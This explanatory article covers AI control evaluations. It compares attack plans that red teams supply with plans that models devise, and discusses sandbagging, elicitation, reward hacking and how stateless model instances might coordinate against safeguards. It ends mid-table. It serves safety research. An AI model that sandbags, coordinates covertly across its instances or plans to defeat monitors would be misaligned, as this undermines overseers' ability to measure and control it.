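# Supplied and model-devised strategies in AI control evaluations

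## What is a supplied strategy, and what is one the model devises?

An AI control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if an AI model were trying to defeat them. The model is usually a language model, which generates text piece by piece and, with suitable software, can also write programs, operate tools and work through long tasks on its own. The safeguards may include a second program that checks the model's output, limits on what the model can access, and people who review anything suspicious. Developers run these tests because they cannot be sure what a model would aim at in every situation. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend is called misaligned, and AI control is the attempt to prevent harm even from such a model.

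In an AI control evaluation, a supplied strategy is an attack plan that people write, or find through a search they run, and then give to the model. A model-devised strategy is an attack plan that the model works out itself from a description of the goal and the situation. A model may carry out an expert's plan very well but be unable to devise a good one itself.

The difference matters for forecasting takeover capability, the ability of AI systems to seize decisive control against human opposition. Systems acting against everyone's wishes would have no expert to plan for them. They would need their own strategic competence, which is the ability to anticipate opponents, allocate resources and revise plans when something goes wrong.

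### Who writes the attack

In an AI control evaluation, the people who play the attacker's side are called the red team, a term borrowed from security work. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group of people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, so that the defenders, the blue team, learn what works. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a human red team that controls every model the safeguards are not supposed to trust and tries to cause a safety violation despite the safeguards.

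The same work distinguishes two arguments a developer can make for a system's safety. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not do the harm in question even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to and relies on safeguards to prevent it. Control evaluations serve the control argument by testing those safeguards, and a weak attack would make them look more effective than they are. This largely explains why people have usually written the strategy themselves.

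Defences have sometimes looked sound because nobody had yet attacked them hard enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts a case from 2018, when numerous papers at one machine-learning conference presented related defences for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Within a few months, another group built stronger attacks that fully broke six of seven defences and partly broke the seventh. For worst-case tests, DeepMind's researchers therefore suggest giving the red team unrealistic advantages, in the hope that the test attack is stronger than any the safeguards would meet in use. One such advantage is a plan that skilled people have carefully prepared.

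Models also make unreliable attackers. A model with safety training may refuse to play the attacker, misread an unusual task, or hold back on purpose. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation, but it is hard to know when they have done enough. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assesses the company's model Claude Opus 4, says that Anthropic lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities and that further work on the instructions might noticeably raise the scores. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, makes the more general point that the worst behaviour testers observe is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A human plan raises that bound without requiring the model to devise the plan itself.

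### Four abilities in a hand of bridge

Suppose the declarer in a game of bridge is one trick short of her target. She plays both her own cards and those of her partner, whose hand lies face up on the table. Each of the four hands plays one card to a trick, in clockwise order, and (trumps aside) the highest card of the suit led wins. Her partner's hand holds the ace and queen of hearts. The ace is sure to win a trick, but the queen might not, because one of the two opponents holds the king and the declarer can't see which.

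A teacher could tell her to use a finesse, which here means leading a small heart from her own hand and playing the queen from the table if the opponent on her left plays low. If that opponent plays the king, she takes it with the ace. The king is on her left about half the time, and in those cases the queen wins a trick now or later and she reaches her target.

With that advice, she needs only execution, which means carrying out a strategy once she knows it. She can still fail at this, because she has to win an earlier trick in her own hand, so that she can lead from there, and she has to have kept a small heart.

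Without the teacher, she has to think of the finesse herself. A beginner may well miss it and play the ace, then the queen, which loses to the king.

A player who thinks of the finesse must still decide whether to try it. Clubs may offer a better chance of the trick she needs. Or the bidding, in which players reveal something about the strength of their hands before play starts, may suggest that the king is on her right, where the finesse fails. To choose a good strategy, she has to compare the candidates and roughly estimate their odds, and a player who comes up with many ideas can be bad at this.

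Ordinary bridge has no counterpart to doing all this while stateless, which means without private memory or communication between instances (separate runs or conversations of a model). In a stateless version of the game, a new player takes the declarer's seat before every trick. The players are equally skilled, and all know the rules, the target and the cards now in front of them, but they don't know what the previous player intended and can't leave a note for the next. If hearts and clubs look about equally promising, one player may begin on hearts and the next may switch to clubs, so that neither suit produces the trick they need.

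If the teacher gives every player the same written plan, the problem mostly disappears. Similarly, a supplied strategy saves each instance of a stateless model from having to search for a plan, and it makes the instances agree on one. A model that reasons well within a single conversation could still do badly when it has to devise its own plan, because its instances have to reach the same plan separately.

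Testers impose statelessness, and not every system in use is stateless. A language model begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless someone connects it to a store of notes, but *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists memory, tools and long-running tasks among the things developers increasingly add to their most capable systems.

Researchers can use harmless tasks to test whether a language model's ability to choose a strategy is separate from its ability to carry one out. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, did so with a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two options, one wanting the picks to match and the other wanting them to differ. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so game theory prescribes a mixed strategy, which picks each action at random with set probabilities. In one task, six language models decided for themselves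 how to play. In another, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models which probabilities to use. Each decision began in a fresh conversation. Access to a random-number tool greatly improved execution, bringing the models close to the stated probabilities, but most of them remained exploitable in the game, where they had to choose the strategy themselves.

### How much help counts as a strategy

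Between a complete plan and no help at all there are several steps, and the bridge player can stand on any of them.

| Help | What the player hears | What she must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan | Lead a small heart from your hand; play the queen unless the king appears | Execute it |
| Procedure | List the suits that could give you another trick, estimate the odds in each, take the best | Find the candidates, judge them, execute one |
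| Hint | Look at the hearts | See the finesse, decide whether to trust it, execute it |
| Goal only | You are one trick short | Find, choose and execute a plan |
| Nothing | No instructions at all | Adopt the goal as well |

Advice about procedure is hard to classify. Telling a card player to compare the odds before choosing reveals nothing about her particular hand, yet it may improve her result a good deal, since she can have all the knowledge she needs and fail to use it in order. Such advice looks more like elicitation than a supplied strategy. But a procedure can be so detailed that it leads to only one plan, and then it is effectively a supplied strategy. There is no natural dividing line between the two, so anyone comparing two tests has to look at what the model received.

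Evaluators can also help a model carry out a strategy without changing the strategy itself. Foster gave the models a record of their own earlier choices in one condition, as a substitute for memory, and the random-number tool in another, as a substitute for an ability to randomize. Neither contains a plan. The record alone did not solve the problem of keeping to the stated probabilities, but the tool helped a lot.

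These distinctions affect how to read the gap, which is the difference between a model's score with a supplied strategy and its score without one. If a model succeeded in 80 attempts out of 100 with a plan and in 30 without, the gap would be 50 percentage points. The gap would shrink if the plan were worse, or if the model working "without" a strategy received a hint and a procedure instead of only the goal. *Singapore Consensus 2026* recommends that evaluation reports record the elicitation procedure, the configuration of the system and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. Reports of the gap need at least this information, because gaps measured from different steps of the table are different quantities.

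Mallen and colleagues (December 2024), in *Subversion Strategy Eval*, found that the language models of that time were poor at devising strategies against safeguards while stateless, but did better with planning help. Several generations of models have appeared since, and developers have run the same kind of test on later ones. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 this way for its risk report, and later Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its *System Card* (2025), the document of test results released with that model.

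### Told to pursue a goal, or pursuing it unasked

The bottom row of the table differs in kind from the others. A player who is told the target and finds the finesse has devised a strategy. A bystander who decides, unasked, that one side ought to lose and works out how to make that happen has also devised a strategy, but has chosen the goal as well, which has little to do with skill at cards.

Researchers call this the difference between capability and propensity. A capability is something a system can do. For abilities that could undermine human control, *Singapore Consensus 2026* uses "propensity" to mean how often and why a system uses them. In its risk report, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks even when people prompted it to. It separately claimed that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to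 the next. Either claim could have been false while the other was true, since a model may be good at strategy without wanting to do harm, or have a harmful goal without knowing how to achieve it.

The term "model-devised strategy" concerns capability. People state the goal, and the model works out how to reach it. Giving the model a goal makes testing practical, because testers who waited for it to misbehave unprompted might wait a long time and learn nothing about its skill. However, Anthropic acknowledged a significant disanalogy between instructed misbehaviour and what it called "organic" misbehaviour. Tests could overestimate a model's skill because they provide a clear goal and a description of its situation, which a model acting unasked would have to work out for itself. They could also underestimate its skill, because the model may treat the exercise as an odd puzzle and perform badly.

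Evidence about strategies that models devise unasked is more limited. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, such as strategic deception and resistance to shutdown. They rated the evidence as a whole "weakly plausible", a label that describes its quality and direction, not a probability. They doubted whether the strategic deception in the studies showed a real goal or only pattern matching under artificial prompts. They thought the studies had shown that models can engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score them, but had left open whether models would do so under natural conditions. The review covers models up to mid-2025, so it does not establish what newer ones would do. Its doubts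 also mostly concern motive rather than skill, so they do little to weaken evidence that a model can produce a good plan on request.

It can even be unclear whether a model was told to do something or did it unasked. Foster listed the prizes for each outcome of his matching-pennies game but never told the models to earn as much as they could. When he raised one of a model's own prizes, every model that reasoned before answering shifted towards the option with that prize.

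## What does a result show when the strategy was supplied, and when it was not?

An AI control evaluation can produce four kinds of result, since the model either gets past the safeguards or fails to, with or without a supplied strategy. These results differ a good deal in what they prove. A failure without a supplied strategy proves the least, although it can look the most reassuring.

### Success and failure, with a plan and without

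If the red team gives a model a plan and the plan works, the result shows that the model can execute that plan, at least under the test conditions, and that the safeguards have a flaw. The developer has to fix the flaw no matter who thought of the plan, because a person could also supply it outside the test. The result also suggests that the model could carry out similar plans, but it doesn't show whether the model would ever have thought of this one itself.

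If the model fails with a supplied plan, the test shows only that it did not manage that plan in those runs. Another plan might have suited it better, possibly one of its own. It is often reasonable to guess that the model would also fail without a supplied plan, since it would have to devise one too, but the result does not make this certain. The failure is more reassuring if the supplied plan was good, and the score does not measure the plan's quality.

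A success proves the most when no strategy was supplied, because the model found a plan, chose it and carried it out. One clean instance is enough to show that it can do this, though measuring how often it can takes more runs. The model may still be recalling a strategy it read in training. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming from its training data. A model would then have to work out such strategies for itself. Whether a plan was recalled hardly matters in a familiar situation, where it works either way, but a model that can only recall plans may have none to use in a new situation. This is a reason to run these tests on invented games or newly built systems.

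When a model fails without a supplied strategy, the cause is hard to identify. The model may never have thought of a workable plan. It may have thought of one but preferred another, or chosen the right one and carried it out badly. It may have misread the task, refused it or held back. The testers may also have stopped too soon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

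Running a test both with and without a supplied strategy helps locate the cause of a failure. If a model fails alone but succeeds with the strategy, it can evidently carry the strategy out, so the problem arises at some earlier step. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, gives a clear example. The testers asked several Claude models to take a harmless action at a low, set rate over many separate runs. Every model took the action at least sometimes when the instructions included a working procedure, but none took it in 4,000 runs when the models had to find a procedure themselves. Anthropic therefore treats whether a model would think of a strategy and whether it could carry it out as separate concerns.

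The gap between a model's scores with and without a supplied strategy can't replace the scores themselves, because it is close to zero for a model that fails both versions of the test and also for a much more dangerous model that passes both.

### Why red teams hand over the plan

Testers who supply the strategy learn less about how inventive the model is. This is mostly deliberate, because they want to know whether the safeguards hold, and safeguards that withstand a carefully prepared plan should also withstand most clumsier ones.

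A fixed plan also makes the test repeatable. If the red team runs the same plan against last month's safeguards and this month's, a change in the score probably comes from the safeguards. If the model improvises, its attacks differ each time, and the testers have to work out whether the defence improved or the attacks happened to be weaker.

A result obtained with a supplied strategy also stays valid for longer. If a developer judges a safeguard adequate because the current model could not think of a way round it, that judgement is out of date once a more inventive model arrives or somebody publishes the idea. A safeguard that held when the model was given the strategy does not depend on the model failing to think of it.

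Supplying the plan is cheap, too, and some arithmetic shows how cheap.

### An illustration: a plan the model finds once in a hundred runs

In this made-up example, a model finds a certain plan in 1% of its runs. When it has the plan, it carries it out successfully 40% of the time. No other plan works, and the runs are independent.

The model scores 40% when it is given the plan. If it has to find the plan itself before executing it, which it manages 1% of the time, it scores 0.4% (0.01 × 0.40).

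Now the testers run the model 200 times unaided. Each run fails with probability 0.996, so the chance that all 200 fail is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%, even though the model has the ability. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a team would need 748 unaided runs, compared with six if the plan were supplied.

The 200 failures should be read as an upper bound on the success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, they exclude rates above about 1.5%, which is nearly four times the true rate here. By the same calculation, the 4,000 blank runs in Anthropic's test exclude rates above roughly 0.075% for that task and those instructions. That result is much stronger, but it still only limits the success rate in a test and can't show that the ability is absent.

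Ordinary programming tests have the same problem. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports experiments with small coding agents, which are models that work through programming tasks with tools. The baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified agents then solved seven of those 83 tasks at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten still has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. The unchanged agent would therefore probably have solved a few of the tasks if it had been run again.

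Reading the transcripts helps more than counting the successes. In the illustrative example, there is about an 87% chance that the plan appears in at least one of the 200 runs, whether or not it works there. Testers who search the transcripts for workable plans will therefore usually find a plan that the score doesn't reflect, if the model writes its reasoning down.

What the 0.4% implies also depends on how many tries the model gets and what it keeps between them. If the 200 runs share nothing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. If a run that finds the plan can pass it to every later run, in effect supplying them with the strategy, the chance rises to about 86%, because each run from the discovery onwards has a 40% chance of success.

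In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how much it matters whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure, for tests that record no successes. These tests divide a long task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. In one example, the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, and a developer wants to claim that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim, at 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same record supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

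When testers supply a strategy, they start the model just after the planning stage and measure only what follows. When they multiply 1% by 40%, they assume that the model executes its own plan exactly as well as one from the red team. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the corresponding condition in their framework the transport assumption, and they stress that the test does not check it. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A model that devised its own plan may know better what to do when a step goes wrong, or its plan may be cruder than the red team's.

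### When the red team's plan is not the limit

The argument from caution depends on the model scoring highest with the human plan and doing worse with any plan it devised itself. If the model or somebody else can find a better plan than the red team's, that score is not an upper limit.

The gap may not reveal this. If, in another 5% of its runs, the model in the illustrative example also found a plan that the red team missed and that works 90% of the time, its unaided score would rise to 4.9%. The comparison would still look comfortable, because the model scores 40% with the red team's plan. But anyone who read the successful runs could pass on the new plan, which would then work 90% of the time it was used.

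There is good evidence that a model can score well below its limit when it is tested only with the testers' first set of instructions. In one AI control evaluation, Anthropic ran an automated search for better instructions for the attacker, which markedly raised the scores of Claude Mythos 5.1 and all but one of the comparison models. A test with only the standard instructions would therefore have underestimated these models. The result does not show that they could have devised the better instructions unaided, because instructions that people find by running a search still count as supplied. Early tests can underestimate human attackers too. Most of the image classifiers of 2018 fell to a stronger attack within months.

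The size of the improvement also varied from model to model, which weakens the argument from repeatability. A plan that the red team tuned for last year's model may suit this year's model poorly. Reusing it keeps the strategy constant when comparing models, but the score falls further below what the new model could achieve with a plan suited to it.

Whether models plan better than a red team probably depends on the field. Models can certainly devise usable methods in some fields. For example, in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents worked out how to train other models. A red team with long experience of a particular kind of computer system may still plan better than any model there, but much worse in a field it barely knows. Where models plan better, a model's failure with a human plan is much less reassuring, because the model might succeed with a better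 plan of its own.

Red teams can address this by running both the supplied and the unaided version and taking the higher score, by letting the model revise the plan it receives, or by having models propose plans for people to select from. Anthropic took a similar approach in the evaluation with the automated search, testing every model with the standard instructions and with those the search had found, then reporting each model's best result. A better plan may still exist, but the result no longer depends on the assumption that people had already found the best one.

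### Did the testers try hard enough?

A low unaided score may also come from weak elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's test measures what the developer's instructions, software and training budget brought out, and that an outsider with better software, more computing power or a different hunch about the model can bring out more.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, reports METR's finding that differences in elicitation changed scores on certain multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR thought it plausible that very expensive software around Claude Opus 4 could make it reliable at many programming tasks that need an hour or more of independent work, for example by running the model 1,000 times and taking a consensus. Anthropic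 had not shown that the model was reliable at such tasks. METR added that this would not be strong evidence of danger, partly because the method is so impractical. Anthropic had already said that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation.

Testers usually check whether weak elicitation explains a score by trying harder to draw out the capability and seeing whether the score changes. They can rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more time to reason, or fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples). If the score stays the same after all of these, weak elicitation is a less likely explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its elicitation plans because its safety framework listed suitable techniques but didn't show that they would match what a determined outsider might do.

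A model's score with a supplied strategy can help explain a low score without one. If the model scores 40% with the plan and the same tools as in the unaided run, it evidently understood the task, could use the tools and did not refuse to take part. That rules out many mundane explanations for the low unaided score, but not faults that affect only planning, such as too little room to reason before the first move.

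Testers can elicit better planning by improving the instructions, but each improvement risks giving the plan away. Past a certain point, they are again measuring how well the model executes a supplied strategy.

### Did the model hold back?

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report argued that pretending to be weak would serve few strategic ends, since people give an unreliable model less to do and so fewer chances to cause harm. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model might want to hide high capabilities from its developers, or mislead them about the longer-term trend, while it waited for a better opportunity. A model could also hold back selectively, executing plans well but never proposing a good one. Its scores would then look just like those of a model with poor strategic competence.

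One way to check for sandbagging is to read what the model wrote. Anthropic had another model grade 800 transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.1 in tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Anthropic calls this audit lightweight, and it can only catch signs that appear in the text.

Another check comes from clinical psychology. A patient who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test scores at chance, so one who scores well below chance must know them and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this on small language models instructed to do badly, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The method would be of little use for strategy anyway, because random guessing almost never produces a working plan. Chance is therefore practically zero, and no score can fall well below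 it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough trial of such methods, a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The other team had to identify those two. With 160 person-hours and every method except training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

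Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it was a poor way to detect sandbagging because it sometimes improved the honest models too. The study used deliberately altered versions of one base model, on tasks with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without having been altered to do so.

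In tests of strategy, a correct demonstration of an attack contains the plan. If the model's score rises after it sees one, the testers can't tell whether the demonstration stopped the model from sandbagging or taught it the plan. Demonstrations from other tasks would avoid this problem, but in the same study they did not stop the sandbagging.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that succeed, so nobody has to show it a plan. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes that if an ability still does not appear after this training, the developer has a stronger case that it is absent, unless the model resists the training. In work by Emil Ryd and colleagues (2026), as summarised by MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, restoring performance reliably took both demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and depended on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. A model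 that succeeds in 0.4% of its runs learns slowly, because it gets a reward only about once in 250 attempts, and one that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from. If the score does rise after thousands of rewarded attempts, the training may have created the skill instead of revealing it.

Outsiders can also ask the developer to confirm their assumptions. METR gave Anthropic a list of them, including that no training had quietly reduced the relevant abilities and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR also interviewed one employee who had not seen the answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistency with them. Such an interview is a useful check on the developer's honesty, but developers can only report what they have noticed.

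### Behaviour on request

All four kinds of result come from models acting on instructions, and spontaneous misbehaviour might look different. Anthropic accepts this point, but in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card it still counts poor results on instructed tests as evidence that the model lacks powerful abilities to undermine oversight.

To test a capability, it is enough to ask the model for the behaviour, because a model that succeeds when asked is capable of it. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that one success doesn't show how reliable the model would be or whether its deployment would allow any harm.

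This reply is convincing when the model succeeds but weaker when it fails. Concluding that a model could not do something unasked because it failed when asked assumes that the request drew out at least as much skill as the model's own aims would. Repeated attempts to improve the elicitation make this assumption more believable.

Estimating how often a model would misbehave unasked requires different tests, which have their own distortions. In July 2026 Anthropic urged caution about the frequencies from its own search for misbehaviour, because it had looked for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to the models. A lower rate in another model might only mean that nobody had found the scenario that would bring out the behaviour.

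## Why is a strategy hard to follow without memory?

Each instance of a stateless model has to act without knowing what the others did or intended. It has to work out from the task description what all the instances together should do, then choose an action that fits.

Game theorists call this imperfect recall, which means acting without information one held earlier. It can also describe a group. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention an older interpretation in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose agents share interests but act on different occasions and have trouble communicating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, likewise treat a team that cannot communicate as one player with a poor memory. The instances of a stateless model are such a team, at least when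 they all pursue the same goal.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate the problem with a man in a bar planning his drive home. He has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

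If the driver could remember whether he had passed the first exit, he would continue there, leave at the second and get 4. Without that memory, he can't follow any plan that treats the two exits differently. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues.

He can do better with a mixed strategy. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

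4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p = 2/3. He then ends up in the disastrous area 3 times in 9, at home 2 times and at the motel 4 times. Tossing a fair coin at each exit does nearly as well, with an average of 1.25. A single toss in the bar would only choose between always leaving and always continuing, so it could never average more than 1.

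*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a lone decision-maker with perfect recall never needs to randomize. The absentminded driver must randomize to do as well as he can, and however intelligent he is, his best mixed strategy earns him only a third of what he would earn with memory.

### Planning in the bar and deciding at the exit

The example became famous for a different reason. The driver seems to have grounds for changing his mind on the way. Suppose he can't randomize and has decided in the bar never to leave the highway. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would then be worth 2 on average and continuing only 1, so he wants to leave. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit. And if he is a driver who leaves at exits, he would have left at the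 first one, so this must be the first exit and he ought to continue, which returns him to his original plan and the same argument for leaving.

Randomizing doesn't remove the difficulty. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit twice for every three times he reaches the first, so at any exit he thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If he now chooses p again, for this exit and any later one, he will want to maximize

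0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits averages only 1, which is worse than the plan he abandoned.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, which averages 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan.

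Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he may soon face identical circumstances. If he instead assumes that he will follow any new strategy from then on, the only plan he never wants to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the bar. They also reviewed three other replies, which started from different assumptions than Aumann and his co-authors but also reached 2/3.

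Wei Dai's forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, suggests a simpler rule: at each exit, the driver should remember or recompute the plan that was best at the start, and carry it out. This seems the most useful rule for a stateless model, which can read the same task description each time. If an instance considers only what is best from here, given where it probably is, it can abandon a good plan. Supplying the instruction "continue with probability 2/3" removes the need to decide which way of reasoning is right.

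The post also notes that several plans can pass the test proposed by Aumann and colleagues even when only one is best. Suppose two instances each choose between a left and a right door, and win 10 if both go left, 1 if both go right and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to go right, neither gains by switching alone, so they may both keep going right and win only 1.

In larger problems, even recomputing may be too hard. Tewolde and colleagues explain that finding the best plan under imperfect recall is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver they tried failed on all but tiny examples. Faster methods look for a plan that no single change of action would improve, much as in the test above, so they can end up with the equivalent of both instances going right.

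### One report from a hundred sensors

Sometimes the instances need to act differently from one another, which is hard if they are identical. Suppose 100 identical sensors detect the same fire and exactly one should report it. The sensors have no serial numbers and can't communicate with each other. The fire station gets 100 calls if their shared rule is to report, and none if the rule is to stay silent.

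Their best strategy is to report at random. If each reports with probability p, the chance of exactly one report is 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹. At p = 1/100 this is about 37%, the highest that any shared rule can achieve. Nobody reports in another 37% of cases, and two or more do in the remaining 26%. If p were set on the mistaken assumption that there are only 20 sensors, it would be 5/100, and the chance of exactly one report would fall to about 3% because the station would usually get several.

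If the sensors had serial numbers, the rule "number 1 reports" would work every time. Without them, each sensor has to work out that it should randomize, and it needs the number of other sensors to calculate the right probability. The harmless task in Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 is similar because the model had to take an action at a low, set rate over many separate runs. Success also depends on how well a model can randomize, which other experiments measure.

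### Twenty instances, one plan

More often, the instances need to follow the same plan. If 20 instances each independently reach the intended plan 90% of the time, all 20 will reach it about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To raise that to 90%, each instance would have to reach the plan about 99.5% of the time.

The calculation gives a low success rate because it requires all 20 instances to agree. If 15 were enough, the group would succeed about 99% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake may do little harm, because 20 instances that all choose the second-best plan still agree.

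Instances can even agree almost perfectly if the software always picks the model's most likely next word and every instance receives exactly the same text. But that would defeat the sensors, because they would all report or all stay silent. In ordinary use, the software usually adds some randomness, and each conversation is different.

### Agreeing without communicating

People often agree without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out for reasons unrelated to the prize.

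Copies of a model should be especially good at coordinating on focal points, since whatever stands out to one copy probably stands out to the others. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, asking each question 90 times with the answers in three different orders. Models from the same family agreed substantially more often than a mixed group did. The models also agreed more often than people when told simply to pick an answer. They lost much of this lead when told to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, some of which depended on cultural knowledge.

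More reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes it made agreement worse. GPT-oss-120B often produced elaborate arguments and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list, which makes instances disagree when they see different orders. Asking for the most culturally relevant option helped a lot, but asking for the one most salient to humans had little effect. So a brief hint from a person can produce agreement that longer reasoning doesn't.

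Each of these was a choice of one answer from a short list, but a plan has many parts. If two instances have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each part of a five-part plan, they agree on the whole plan only 59% of the time. An opponent is also likely to expect an obvious plan, so in a contest the instances may have to choose between a plan they can agree on and one that will surprise the opponent.

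### Thinking of a number

A language model can lack memory even within one conversation. It sees the text so far, but may have no record of anything it decided without writing it down. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 models, the newest from April 2025. "Latent state persistence" is their name for the ability to retain an unwritten piece of information from one turn to the next.

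Researchers asked each of 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was one particular number. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model had a number in mind, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten questions should add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, so they answered "no" almost every time.

Three models had totals close to 1, but this doesn't prove that they remembered a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. It also strongly preferred 7, saying "yes" to it in about 60% of trials. With less randomness in its output, that share rose to about 90%, and the total stayed near 1. A model that always settles on 7 as a focal point would pass the test without remembering anything.

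Huang and colleagues also had two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-Mini, think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, for example in weight or length. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 runs, while GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of its runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the missing memory. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still avoided contradictions in only 27.5% of its runs, so much of the trouble evidently came from errors in carrying out the task.

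In a third experiment, the models had to think of four numbers and follow a magician's routine of moving and discarding them, after which two numbers should match. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26% of 150 runs, and most succeeded in fewer than 6%. Among models that reason in writing before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 runs and o3-Mini in 97%, but o4-Mini succeeded in only 36%. All the instructions are on the page by the end of the routine, so a model can choose four numbers then and work through every step without having remembered anything.

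### Hosting a game of Hangman

That method fails if the model has to give answers along the way that depend on its secret. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a host who sees only the public conversation can't guarantee consistent answers while more than one word still fits it. Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" both fit and the player guesses A. The right answer is yes for "planet" and no for "puzzle", but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the host can't tell from it which answer to give.

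The proof applies to a host who could have chosen either word. A host who always chooses "planet" would be consistent without memory, but anyone who knew the habit could guess the word at once.

To measure consistency, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play against four models for a few turns, then split the conversation into parallel copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Each model played 50 games under each condition.

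| What the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
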